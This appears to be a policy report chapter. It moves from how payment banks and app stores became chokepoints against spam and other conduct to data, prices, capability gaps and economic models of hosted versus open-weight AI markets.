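| Service the spammers needed | Concentration in 2010 | Cost of a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | One Russian registrar had almost 40% of the names | Often under $1 |
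| Web server | 100 internet addresses hosted the sites behind over 80% of the spam | $5 to $200 per thousand hijacked computers |
| Merchant bank | Three banks served over 95% of the spam | At least five days, fees, and a deposit out of sales |

Somebody looking only at the middle column might have gone after the Russian registrar. The spammers would have bought new names the same afternoon.

The team kept placing orders for another four months and found only one new bank, but three of the largest medicine programmes had moved to it from another bank in the same country. The supply of willing banks was therefore small but not fixed. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) cautioned that spammers had recovered from major setbacks before and that much spam did not directly sell anything. It also reported that the Norwegian parent of the Latvian bank had already confirmed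 dropping the customer concerned.

### When the card networks acted

Levchenko and colleagues had proposed that American banks refuse to pay blacklisted banks. Investigators could update the blacklist with a few test purchases, faster than a seller could open a new account. The card networks' measures were slightly different. In June 2011 Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk, required any bank taking on new high-risk online merchants to have $100 million in capital, and raised its fines. Card networks also agreed to act on complaints from brand owners. A software company could buy a pirated copy of its own product and report the transaction. The network would then identify the seller's bank and demand that it deal with the account.

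In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 sales programmes and their banks over two years. A focused campaign devastated the sale of counterfeit software by credit card. Efforts against medicine sellers were less careful and did less damage. Even so, some of those programmes closed, and others turned to riskier ways of taking payment or completed fewer orders. The surviving merchants developed countermeasures, so investigators had to keep making complaints.

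The researchers observed campaigns that others had chosen to run, and medicines may differ from software in ways unrelated to the quality of enforcement. Still, the mechanism is convincing. Few spammers would have minded losing a domain name, but over 95% of one large online pharmacy's revenue came through card networks. Banks that accepted risky merchants commonly held back 10% of those merchants' revenue for three to six months, and a merchant who lost an account could lose hundreds of thousands of dollars with it.

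Payment companies could also use this power against people whom no court had found guilty of anything. In December 2010 Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which had begun publishing leaked American diplomatic cables. WikiLeaks said the following year that it had lost 95% of its revenue. Like the pill sellers, and for the same reason, its supporters could not simply switch to another card network.

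### App stores, search engines and platforms

Other companies became points of control by making the open internet easier to use. A search engine can hide a page from most people by removing it from the results, even though the page stays on the web. Facebook and YouTube run on open protocols, yet each decides what stays on its own site. In 2007 YouTube introduced Content ID, which compares uploads with files from copyright owners. This goes well beyond the 1998 law, which requires sites to remove material when they are notified.

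Apple went further with the iPhone. When it opened its App Store in 2008, it reviewed every app and gave ordinary users no other way to install one. Google let Android users install apps from elsewhere, though most people used its store. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, both companies removed Parler, a social network popular with Trump supporters, because of posts encouraging violence. The website and existing copies of the app still worked until Amazon stopped hosting the company. The app stores had limited Parler's growth, but Amazon's decision took it offline for about a month, until it found another host.

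Apple's control over iPhone apps depended on its running the only app store. Competition has weakened that control since 2024, when European competition law began requiring Apple to allow rival app stores on iPhones in the European Union. In early 2025, one of them began offering a pornography app of a kind that Apple had always refused.

These companies made a lot of mistakes. In 2016 Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield published a study of copyright notices, most of them sent to Google's search engine. About 4% named material that did not match the work in question, and there was some doubt about the validity of over a quarter. This supports Wilkinson's worry about careless complaints, though a flawed notice does not always lead to a removal. YouTube reported over 722 million Content ID claims in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of them but won about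 60% of those disputes, so about 2.2 million claims were mistaken. There were presumably more, because this count leaves out mistaken claims that uploaders didn't know how to dispute or were afraid to.

Crude tools had worse results. A 2002 Pennsylvania law let the state's attorney general order internet providers to block websites with child sexual abuse material. The providers mostly blocked numerical internet addresses, which thousands of unrelated websites may share. They cut off more than a million innocent sites while blocking fewer than 400 targeted ones, and a federal court struck the law down in 2004.

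### Finding the narrow places

Once no single owner ran the network, control moved to whichever firms were hard to replace. Open protocols made some intermediaries interchangeable, including internet providers, registrars and web hosts, but not merchant banks or iPhone app stores. Nobody designed this arrangement. Most of the industry's effort against spam had gone into filtering messages, and researchers had to examine a billion links and make more than a hundred purchases to establish that the banks were a better target. Finding the equivalent in AI will probably require measurement too, including how hard firms are to replace as well as how large the biggest ones are.

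The search for a chokepoint may also fail. A chokepoint affects only conduct that has to pass through it, and the banks mattered because the pill sellers wanted card payments from Western customers. Ransomware gangs later avoided merchant banks by demanding Bitcoin. File-sharers needed no payments, and neither did whoever advertised the T-shirts under Kenneth Zeran's phone number, since they never sold any.

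## Market data: how much hosted and open-weight models are used, and at what price

Researchers found the banks spammers relied on by measuring which suppliers were hard to replace. Doing the same for AI would require data on how much people use each model and how readily they switch, and nobody has complete figures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish most of their usage data, and people who run open-weight models on their own computers don't report their usage to anyone.

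Much of the published evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to hundreds of hosted and open-weight models through one API. Its customers can switch models by changing one setting in their software. OpenRouter publishes each model's usage in tokens, the units of text that models read and write, each roughly a word long.

### Usage and revenue on OpenRouter

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah et al., 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens, focusing on November 2024 to November 2025. The team came from OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter. They knew the model, time and length of each request but had no access to the text.

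Hosted models from outside China handled 70% of tokens in an average week. Open-weight models reached about a third of usage by late 2025, largely because Chinese open-weight models grew from 1.2% of usage in their weakest week to nearly 30% in their strongest. More than half of open-weight usage was role-play and storytelling. The study described roughly 30% as the equilibrium share for open-weight models.

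Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimated from OpenRouter data that hosted models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI received 64% of traffic in a week of January 2025, 62% a year later, and only 23% in a week of July 2026. Not all of the remaining traffic went to open-weight models, since other companies also sell hosted models. Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, a venture investor's blog post from mid-2026, gives open-weight models 69.1% of the tokens that could be sorted into open and closed. The four companies' weekly usage still rose nearly fortyfold over those 18 months, while total OpenRouter usage grew from 0.53 trillion to 58 trillion tokens a week.

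*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), by Nagle at MIT and Yue at Georgia Tech, also used OpenRouter data. It found that hosted models had about 80% of tokens and 96% of revenue from May to September 2025. The newer data show the opposite for tokens because the market has changed a great deal since then.

Hosted models' share of revenue may have fallen less than their share of tokens. In the week of 14 September 2025, hosted models from the ten biggest developers brought in $4.2 million through OpenRouter, $2.7 million of it for Anthropic, while open-weight models brought in $142,000. Hosted tokens cost about six times as much as open-weight tokens on average. If that ratio had still applied in mid-2026, open-weight models would have earned about a quarter of the revenue with 69% of the tokens. MindStudio's *Open Weights vs Closed Weights* reports that on Vercel, a hosting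 platform, open-weight models overtook hosted ones in tokens between June and August, but hosted models still earned most of the revenue. This source is a software vendor's blog, so it is weaker evidence than the academic studies.

### How customers respond to price and to new models

Aubakirova and colleagues plotted each model's total usage against its cost and found an almost flat line. A model that cost 10% less was used only 0.5% to 0.7% more. They took this as a sign that demand is not very sensitive to price.

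The plot can't show that, because it compares different models rather than following one model through a price change. Better models tend to cost more, so differences in quality hide the effect of price on usage. Claude Sonnet 4 cost about 37 times as much per token as Qwen 2 7B, a small open-weight model, and had thousands of times the usage, but this doesn't mean Alibaba could attract customers by raising Qwen's price.

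*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) provides better evidence on switching. It tracks the weekly revenue of 176 model versions on OpenRouter. Measured from one month after launch, a version near the frontier typically lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks and about 96% within a year. Newer models from rival companies took four-fifths of the lost share. Most of this shift happened within individual applications, so the same customers were changing models. Because the market was growing fast, the typical version's revenue in dollars hardly fell.

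How quickly customers moved depended on the task. In programming, a frontier version's share of tokens halved in nine weeks. In role-play it took seven months to halve, and in translation it didn't decline. Aubakirova and colleagues also found a few loyal groups. For example, about 40% of the people who began using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 were still active five months later.

This makes Kraakman's condition about market alternatives look harder to meet. A developer who can replace a model within weeks because a rival writes better code could also replace it because it refuses a request. But OpenRouter's customers switch models more readily than most, and many chose the marketplace because it makes switching easy.

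### What large companies buy

The claim that three providers hold 88% of enterprise use in the United States comes from Menlo Ventures, another venture capital firm. For *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) surveyed 495 American executives and technical leaders in November 2025, all at companies already using AI. Respondents estimated how much of their work ran on each model. Menlo weighted the answers by the size of the business and checked them against published accounts where it could. It estimated that Anthropic had 40% of spending on model APIs, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Open-weight models had 11%, down from 19% a year earlier, and Chinese open-weight models had 1%.

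Menlo, which has invested in Anthropic, ranked Anthropic first, while a rival survey by a16z, an investor in OpenAI, put OpenAI first with about 56% of spending. The Decoder reports that a16z's respondents expected OpenAI to have 53% in 2026 and Anthropic and Google 18% each, a combined 89%. That is almost exactly the combined share Menlo found for the top three. Because the two investors have opposing interests, the combined share deserves more trust than either ranking.

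These surveys and the OpenRouter data describe different buyers. OpenRouter handles about 1% of the world's spending on inference, according to *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Eastwood's MIT Sloan article on Nagle and Yue's work. Zhang and colleagues describe its customers as application developers who want to be able to switch. OpenRouter's data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts and the hosted providers' own apps, such as ChatGPT. The surveys also measure spending, which understates how much cheap models are used, and they predate the swing of 2026.

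These figures barely include self-hosted use. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers pays nobody by the token, and Nagle and Yue consider a complete count nearly impossible. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) quotes Meta's 2024 announcement that people had downloaded its Llama models nearly 350 million times. However, a downloaded model may serve thousands of people or never run at all.

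The gap in the data also matters for oversight. Every token in OpenRouter's statistics, including those from open-weight models, passed through the machines of a company that could have inspected it. The uncounted tokens are mostly ones that no outside company could have seen. Open-weight models' share of OpenRouter tokens therefore doesn't show what share of AI use has escaped monitoring, and nobody knows that share.

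### Prices

Open-weight models were cheap in 2025 partly because anyone could sell access to them. Nagle and Yue counted 16 companies offering DeepSeek-V3, while GPT-5 was available only from OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Eastwood gives average prices of $0.23 per million tokens for open-weight models and $1.86 for hosted ones. Nagle and Yue estimated that customers worldwide could have saved about $25 billion in 2025 by moving from hosted models to open-weight ones that were cheaper and scored better on benchmarks. The estimate does not include anything else a buyer might reasonably pay for, such as reliability or not having to rebuild an application.

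The discount has since shrunk at the top of the market. The prices below are in dollars per million tokens. They come from Taboga and, for October 2026, from *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026).

| Date | Model | Type | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | Open-weight | 0.55 | 2.19 |
| January 2025 | OpenAI o1-preview | Hosted | 15.00 | 60.00 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 3.00 | 15.00 |
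| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 1.40 | 4.40 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Hosted | 5.00 | 30.00 |
| July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | Hosted | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open-weight | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Hosted | 2.00 | 10.00 |

R1 cost about a twenty-seventh as much as OpenAI's reasoning model. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, cost half as much per output token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used a lot of tokens to reach an answer, so running a standard set of tests on it cost only 29% less. The same tests cost nearly four times as much on K3 as on Grok 4.5, a hosted model. Three months later, K3.1 Pro had the same list price as one of OpenAI's models. Cheap open-weight models still exist. Tunguz (2026) calculated that DeepSeek V4 Flash cost about 90% less than GPT-5.2 in July 2026, but the median open-weight model near the frontier cost only about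 15% less.

Prices for a given level of ability are falling for both hosted and open-weight models. Zhang and colleagues estimate that prices fell about 70% a year after adjusting for quality. Almost all of the fall came from new models, since developers rarely changed the price of existing ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year, or by more than 90%. The two estimates measure different things. A customer who always switches to the cheapest model that can do the job will save faster than the market as a whole.

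### Where open-weight models come from

Chinese models account for most of the use of open-weight models on OpenRouter. Aubakirova and colleagues list the ten developers whose open-weight models processed the most tokens in the year to November 2025. Five Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and Moonshot) account for 23.3 trillion of the list's 33.8 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek alone for 14.4 trillion. Meta, OpenAI and Google account for a combined 6.4 trillion.

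American companies have released more open-weight models since DeepSeek R1 appeared, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Nvidia's Nemotron. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the leading models on 3 December 2026 and found the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about three months behind China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If every American developer stopped publishing weights, people could still download today's most capable open-weight model.

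### How far open-weight models trail

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones range from three to ten months, depending on the test. Raschka took the best open-weight model's score on the Progress Index, a general measure from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and found the first day a publicly available hosted model had matched it. Epoch AI uses its own general index and reports the average lag over a period. *How far behind are open models?* combined 17 benchmarks, eight of which use questions kept private from developers.

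Epoch AI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) separately measured AI models' hacking ability. Epoch AI's estimate is on its *Open-weight models* page. AISI tested models on individual hacking tasks and on simulated computer networks, and The Decoder reports its results in *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

| Ability tested | Source and date | Gap |
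|---|---|---|
| General (Progress Index) | Raschka, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| General (Epoch Capabilities Index) | Epoch AI, October 2025 | 3 months |
| General (Epoch Capabilities Index) | Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mixed, public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Mixed, private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
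| Hacking | AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The gap on Raschka's measure depends on the date it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, even if no hosted model improves. It was 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November 2026, and had grown to 93 days by 3 December.

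Open-weight models' lag behind hosted models shrank in 2024 and early 2025 and does not seem to have shrunk much since. Nagle and Yue found that open-weight models took 27 weeks to match the best hosted score on a graduate-level science test in the first half of 2024, and 13 weeks a year later. There is little trend in Raschka's data, where the lag at release was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon Ergo.

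The larger gap on private benchmarks suggests that some open-weight models do well on public tests because their developers prepared for those tests. The gap may also be larger because private benchmarks cover harder or less common skills. The newsletter Interconnects, whose author works on open models, similarly bet that an earlier Artificial Analysis index represented the frontier poorly and that open models were not really closer to it than ever. Three months is therefore probably the low end of the lag in general ability.

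For hacking, AISI found that the gap between the best hosted models and open-weight models had narrowed from six to ten months to four to seven. AISI regards this gap as time for defenders to use the best hosted models to fix weaknesses before anyone can download the same abilities without the safeguards. Half a year is a short time for that, and models behind the frontier can already do damage. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users received the updates. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

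These comparisons all leave out models that companies have built but not released, so the gap between what a laboratory has and what the public can download is larger than they show. But for someone refused by a hosted provider, the relevant gap is between publicly available models.

### What financial markets made of open-weight releases

Björkegren studied how American markets moved around 47 model releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 of them open-weight and 24 closed. The study estimates the average change on each day from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after, accounting for overlapping windows, and adds these changes up. Its main results are that yields on long-term government bonds, the returns investors receive for lending to the government, fell by about 10 basis points (a tenth of a percentage point) around closed releases and rose by about the same amount around open-weight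 ones.

One theory is that people who expect either enormous abundance or extinction have less reason to save, which pushes yields up. On that reading, investors thought open-weight releases made extreme outcomes more likely. Yields may equally have risen because investors expected more companies to borrow money to build their own AI systems. The results also depend on the assumption that release dates are unrelated to other news that moves bonds. The statistical evidence is stronger for a difference between the two kinds of release than for a rise around open-weight releases alone, and the results for technology shares are too noisy to support a conclusion.

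Taboga's study concerns share prices after just two releases. It reports raw price changes, without subtracting what the shares might have done anyway.

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | No data | −35.1% |

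DeepSeek had reported very low training costs, and investors apparently concluded that AI would need fewer chips. Kimi K3 was priced like its American competitors, and two Chinese companies that also sold near-frontier models and had little other business lost the most. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but earn their money elsewhere, lost less than 2%.

This is a plausible reading, but Taboga does not present it as cause and effect. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 chip shares were already falling and the conflict between the United States and Iran was escalating. The dates are also a problem, because a window chosen for its price movements is bound to contain some. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, but the window starts four days later because market commentators said prices reacted then.

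Share prices can show which companies investors expected to lose profits, but investors can be wrong. In January 2025 they feared that demand for chips would collapse, but Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion that spring to $82 billion a year later.

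## Economic models and forecasts: which market structure is likely for AI

Usage and prices show what the AI market looks like now, but predicting its future structure requires a theory of why one firm comes to dominate some markets while others stay open. Much of that theory goes back to Katz and Shapiro's *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985), which deals with products such as telephones and home computers.

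### Network effects and compatibility

In Katz and Shapiro's model, customers decide whether to buy before they know how many others will. Each is willing to pay r + v(y), where r is the product's standalone value to that customer and v(y) is the extra value of a network they expect to have y users. This extra value rises with the size of the network, but each new user adds less than the one before. The model's equilibria are the outcomes in which everyone's expectations turn out to be correct.

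When firms' products are incompatible, several outcomes are possible. The firms may share the market, or one firm may win because customers expect it to and are therefore willing to pay more for its product. When the products are compatible, all the users form one network, and the only possible outcome is that the firms share the market equally.

A made-up example shows who gains. Suppose two firms have no production costs, and raising the price by a dollar always loses a million customers. The keenest customer would pay $10 for the product alone, and belonging to any network of more than ten million people is worth another $12. Katz and Shapiro's equations then give these results:

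| | Incompatible, with everyone expecting the leader to win | Compatible |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $11.00 | $7.33 |
| Leader's customers | 11 million | 7.3 million |
| Follower's customers | None | 7.3 million |
| Leader's profit | $121 million | $54 million |
| Follower's profit | None | $54 million |
| Customers' gain, after paying | $60.5 million | $108 million |

In the first column, the leader's customers pay $11 and get $12 of network value, so the follower would have to pay people to join its empty network. Compatibility costs the leader $67 million and brings the follower $54 million. Together the firms lose $13 million, but customers gain more than that. This matches the general finding that large firms tend to resist compatibility, small firms tend to seek it, and firms collectively want less of it than would be good for society.

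Whether the leader can prevent compatibility depends on how the firms would achieve it. A common standard needs every firm's agreement, so the leader can veto it. But a follower can build an adapter by itself, as Honeywell did in the 1960s with a program that let its computers run software written for IBM's. The leader may then try to block the adapter, roughly as AOL did with rival messaging services.

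Network effects are much weaker for AI models than for messaging. A chatbot answers a question equally well whether or not the user's friends use it. Indirect network effects matter more, because a popular model attracts more tools and applications. OpenAI tried to use its early lead to attract them, first with plugins for ChatGPT and then with a store for customised versions of it. Anthropic, which was behind, published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for anyone to use. *Open Protocols Can Prevent AI Monopolies* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Google announced support for MCP after outside developers had adopted it.

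The theory explains Anthropic's decision better than OpenAI's, since it predicts that a leader with a valuable network would refuse. OpenAI probably had little network to protect and would have cut its models off from thousands of tools by staying out. The economist Stephen Margolis, a critic of this line of research, argues that ownership and contracts can address many network effects. That seems right for AI tools, where a company that wants a connection can usually pay somebody to build it.

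### Giving away one layer to sell another

Selling computing power can give a company a reason to train an expensive model and then publish the weights, which network effects don't explain. Customers need a model and computing power together, so they care about the total price. If a finished job is worth $10 to a customer and the model costs $6, a seller of computing power can charge at most $4. If the model is free, it can charge up to $10. The seller therefore benefits from cheap models, provided competition doesn't force it to pass the whole saving on to customers.

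Amazon, the largest cloud company, released its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December 2026. Fried (2026) reported in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* that it came out alongside a new chip-and-computing system. Anyone may run, modify and redistribute Ergo without a licence fee, subject to some conditions. But a company with revenue above $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Amazon to sell Ergo as a service, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). This makes it harder for another large cloud company to use the model to win the hosting business.

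Openness can also reassure customers who worry that a supplier will raise its prices once they depend on it. Katz and Shapiro's later article, *Systems Competition and Network Effects* (1994), covers markets in which people use several products together. According to a summary by Living Economics, one of its points is that a newcomer can commit to competitive future prices by letting independent companies supply the products that go with its own. Published weights are a stronger commitment, because other companies can sell the model itself. Amazon's licence weakens that commitment, since the companies most able to undercut Amazon need its permission.

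Foster calls this sort of motive "strategic market openness" and expects it to keep openness important in AI, and perhaps to expand it. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2024) are gloomier in *Old Moats for New Models*. They argue that even if models are easy to copy, the market will probably become concentrated, because large firms control other things that newcomers need, such as specialised infrastructure. They think the best hope for open AI may be a "rogue" technology giant that uses openness against the others. Ergo fits that description fairly well. Their argument also implies that free models can spread while power stays concentrated in computing.

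### When a developer gains from being open

A developer that makes its model easier to use may also be making it easier to leave. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised November 2026), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, built a model of this trade-off. It has an established developer (the incumbent), a rival that arrives later (the entrant), a company that builds an application on one of their models (the deployer), and the people who use the application. Openness covers anything that makes a model easier to adapt, from good documentation to downloadable weights. Events run as follows:

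1. The incumbent chooses how open to be and whether to charge a high or a low fee for each unit of use.
2. The deployer decides how much effort to put into adapting the model. More effort makes a better application, which people use more.
3. The entrant arrives with a low fee, and the deployer chooses a model for the second period.
4. The deployer adapts the chosen model, and people use the new version.

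In the first period, reaching quality Q₁ costs the deployer cQ₁²/(1 + η₁), where c is the difficulty of the work and η₁ is the incumbent's openness. If the deployer stays with the incumbent in the second period, its costs fall by a factor of 1 + kQ₁ because it has learned how that model behaves. Here k is how much the deployer learns from each unit of use. If it switches to the entrant, its costs fall by a factor of 1 + η₁ instead, because what the incumbent published also helps people adapt a rival's model. When the two developers otherwise offer the same terms, the deployer stays if kQ₁ is at least η₁.

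The incumbent's best strategy depends on k. The table uses one set of the paper's illustrative values: the deployer earns 5 per unit of use, the fee is 2.5 or 0.5, openness can be at most 1.5, and c is 1.

| Strategy | Strength of learning, k | First-period fee | First-period openness | Model used in the second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Up to 0.19 | High | 1.5 | Entrant's |
| Defend | 0.19 to 0.24 | High | 0.32 to 0.42 | Incumbent's |
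| Dominate | 0.24 to 0.27 | Low | 1.14 to 1.5 | Incumbent's |

When learning is weak, keeping the deployer would cost the incumbent too much, so it opens up fully, charges the high fee while it can, and lets the deployer leave. When learning is somewhat stronger, the deployer is worth keeping, so the incumbent holds back information that would help the deployer leave. When learning is stronger still, the incumbent cuts its fee so that the deployer uses the model heavily. The experience the deployer gains ties it to the model, so the incumbent can be much more open and still keep the deployer.

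A law requiring full openness would change nothing under Harvest and would raise total welfare under Defend. Under Dominate it can lower total welfare, which Xu and colleagues call an "openness trap". The incumbent can no longer keep the deployer, so it has no reason to charge a low fee. When k is 0.26, the law raises openness only from 1.41 to 1.5, but the fee rises from 0.5 to 2.5. The deployer's effort falls from 5.4 to 3.1 in the first period and rises from 13.6 to 14.1 in the second. Total welfare falls by about 3%.

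With these values, the trap exists only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267. The values are invented, so this range doesn't show how common the trap would be in practice. The result is a warning about a special case, not a general argument against openness rules. The trap can also disappear if the deployer's experience carries over to a rival's model.

Subsidies can backfire in a similar way. Near the border between Dominate and Defend, a small subsidy for using AI can lead the incumbent to raise its fee by more than the subsidy and become less open. A merger between the incumbent and the deployer helps when learning is strong, because it removes the fee between them, but when learning is weak the merger may do harm by tying the application to a model that is harder to adapt than the entrant's.

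Customers on OpenRouter abandon models within weeks, so k is probably low for many developers of AI applications. The theory then predicts Harvest, with full openness, yet OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of their best models. The prediction is probably wrong because the theory assumes that a fully open incumbent can still charge its fee. In practice, other companies start selling a model as soon as its weights are public, and competition pushes the price down. The theory is therefore better at explaining documentation and tools than the decision to publish a frontier model's weights. It also assumes that the two developers' models are equally capable and leaves out the cost of training them.

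### One buyer's choice between Ergo and Claude

Buyers notice capability and cost first. Amazon (2026) tested Ergo on programming tasks that it had taken from its own businesses and kept out of the training data. Ergo solved 65% of them, and Anthropic's hosted Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85%. Ergo cost $1.41 per task, about a tenth as much as Opus.

Suppose a solved task is worth V to the buyer, a failed one is worth nothing, and Opus costs c per task. Opus is the better choice when

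0.85V − c > 0.65V − 0.1c

which simplifies to 0.20V > 0.9c, or V > 4.5c. With c at $14.10, a solved task has to be worth more than about $63. Many programming tasks are worth far more than that to a company, while sorting one customer email is worth far less.

A lower price for Ergo would hardly change this. If Ergo were free, the threshold would rise only from 4.5c to 5c, or about $70. If Anthropic halved the price of Opus, the threshold would fall to about $28. Open-weight developers could gain more by closing the gap in ability, as long as hosted models didn't also get cheaper.

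Failures often cost money too, because a person has to find and fix the mistake. If each failure costs F, Opus is the better buy when V + F > 4.5c. The next table shows how this threshold changes with the gap in pass rates, at the same prices.

| Gap in pass rate | Opus wins above this value if failures cost nothing | Opus wins above this value if each failure costs $20 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | $63 | $43 |
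| 10 points | $127 | $107 |
| 5 points | $254 | $234 |

Many buyers would do better to use both models. If an automatic test can detect failures, a company can give every task to Ergo first and pass the failures to Opus. This costs a little over $6 per task on average, less than half the price of using Opus alone, and solves at least as many tasks. If a person has to check each answer, the extra checks cancel the savings once each costs more than about $22. The Rundown AI advises buyers to compare the cost of an accepted result, including retries and human review.

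The 20-point gap is specific to one test. On DeepSWE, a public programming test, Ergo scored 74% and Opus 71%, so a buyer would have no reason to pay more for Opus for those tasks. But on Amazon's test of very long tasks, Ergo scored 20% and Opus 60%. Amazon had an interest in the results and ran many of the tests itself, though it did publish the ones on which Ergo scored much lower.

In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, Bien describes a small independent comparison in which each model turned a podcast transcript into a summary with links. Opus cost $1.04 and supplied 32 verified links, while Ergo cost between $0.21 and $0.35 and supplied 20. Opus also asked whether to leave out a personal topic that the guest had raised, while Ergo included it without asking. Bien preferred Opus for this job even at three to five times the cost. One run of each model proves little, but publishing something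 private about a guest is an example of a failure whose harm a pass rate doesn't measure.

If other buyers make similar calculations, the market will divide by task. Hosted models will get the work where mistakes are expensive or where they perform much better than open-weight models, and open-weight models will get large amounts of cheaper work. This fits usage on OpenRouter, where open-weight models have a much larger share of tokens than of revenue.

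### The causes of the 1990s outcome, applied to AI

Many **outside contributors** work on open AI. Xu and colleagues cite Hugging Face's count of more than 150,000 published variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. But these contributions don't give all users another reason to use open AI, as each new website gave all internet users another reason to be online. A better Māori speech model doesn't help a programmer in Texas. Tools that use MCP are more like websites in this respect, and by July 2025 there were already more than 5,000 MCP servers, the programs that offer such tools. But hosted models can use these tools as easily as open-weight models can, so growth in the number of tools doesn't favour either.

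Starting a company that sells access to an open-weight model is fairly easy, as starting a small internet provider was in the 1990s, because a newcomer can rent chips and download the model. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such company, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API had handled in late March. The comparison with internet providers does not extend to training a leading model, which takes far more money. Foster cites reports that Meta planned to spend $60 billion to $65 billion on AI infrastructure and equipment.

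**Public funding.** Governments pay for some AI, as the US government once paid for the internet's main network. A Swiss public consortium trained a model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. The European Union's AI Factories programme gives companies access to supercomputers. But companies pay for the open-weight models that come closest to the best hosted ones.

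**Switching costs** are lower than in the 1990s for many software developers, but may be higher for ordinary users. Moure and colleagues point out that ChatGPT remembers personal details to improve its answers, and that in 2025 OpenAI didn't let other developers read those memories even with the user's consent. Someone who leaves ChatGPT would have to start again with an assistant that has no information about them. Familiarity and chat rooms kept many members on AOL, and an assistant with years of a user's personal history could be even harder to leave.

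**Regulated lower layers.** American telephone rules let small internet providers reach their customers without asking permission. No similar American rule makes a cloud company rent its chips to a rival or makes a developer sell access to its model. Anthropic temporarily cut off direct access to Claude for Windsurf, a coding application that OpenAI was planning to buy. Workplace services such as Slack and Notion have begun limiting what an outside company, Glean, can read through their APIs, while launching products that compete with it. AI companies are thus closer to the position of the internet providers that wanted to use Time Warner's cables in 2000.

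Open-weight models also differ from internet protocols in the maintenance they need. Committees could maintain the internet's protocols at modest cost, and a web page written in 1995 still opens in a modern browser. An open-weight model keeps working too, but newer models soon overtake it, and somebody has to pay to train a successor. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model was about three months behind in December 2026. If nobody paid for a successor, it would be more than a year behind by the end of 2027.

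Companies that pay to develop open-weight models can change their minds about releasing them. Meta made Llama's weights widely available until 2025, but in April 2026 it released its next model, Muse Spark, only through its own apps and an API. Amazon's comparison from December 2026 lists Muse Spark Open among the open-weight models, so Meta seems to have resumed publishing weights within the year. No company could have withdrawn the web's protocols in this way, because they didn't depend on a company continuing to pay for them.

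### Four forecasts

Mozilla expects open models to do to AI what the open web did to closed services. Its report puts the best open model three points behind the closed leader on a general index, at 60% of the price. It also calculates that open and closed models are both good enough for tasks that would take a person less than eight hours. On this view, models are becoming a commodity, which customers buy from the cheapest supplier. Cloutier and colleagues note that this would be disastrous for the leading laboratories' profits. They consider the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of much of the coding and agent work that brought Anthropic's annualised revenue to more than $65 billion.

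This forecast would come true only if several companies keep paying for open-weight models, customers can switch easily, and those models can still do most of the valuable work. The first two conditions hold for now. The third is doubtful, because buyers find new uses for the best models as they improve. In Amazon's test of very long tasks, Claude Fable 5.2, a newer hosted model than Opus 5.5, solved 73%, while the best-scoring open-weight model, Ergo, solved 20%. Mozilla itself says that the gap "resets every release cycle", so developers of hosted models keep having something better to sell, at least for a few months. Mozilla is also not a neutral forecaster, because it exists to promote open software.

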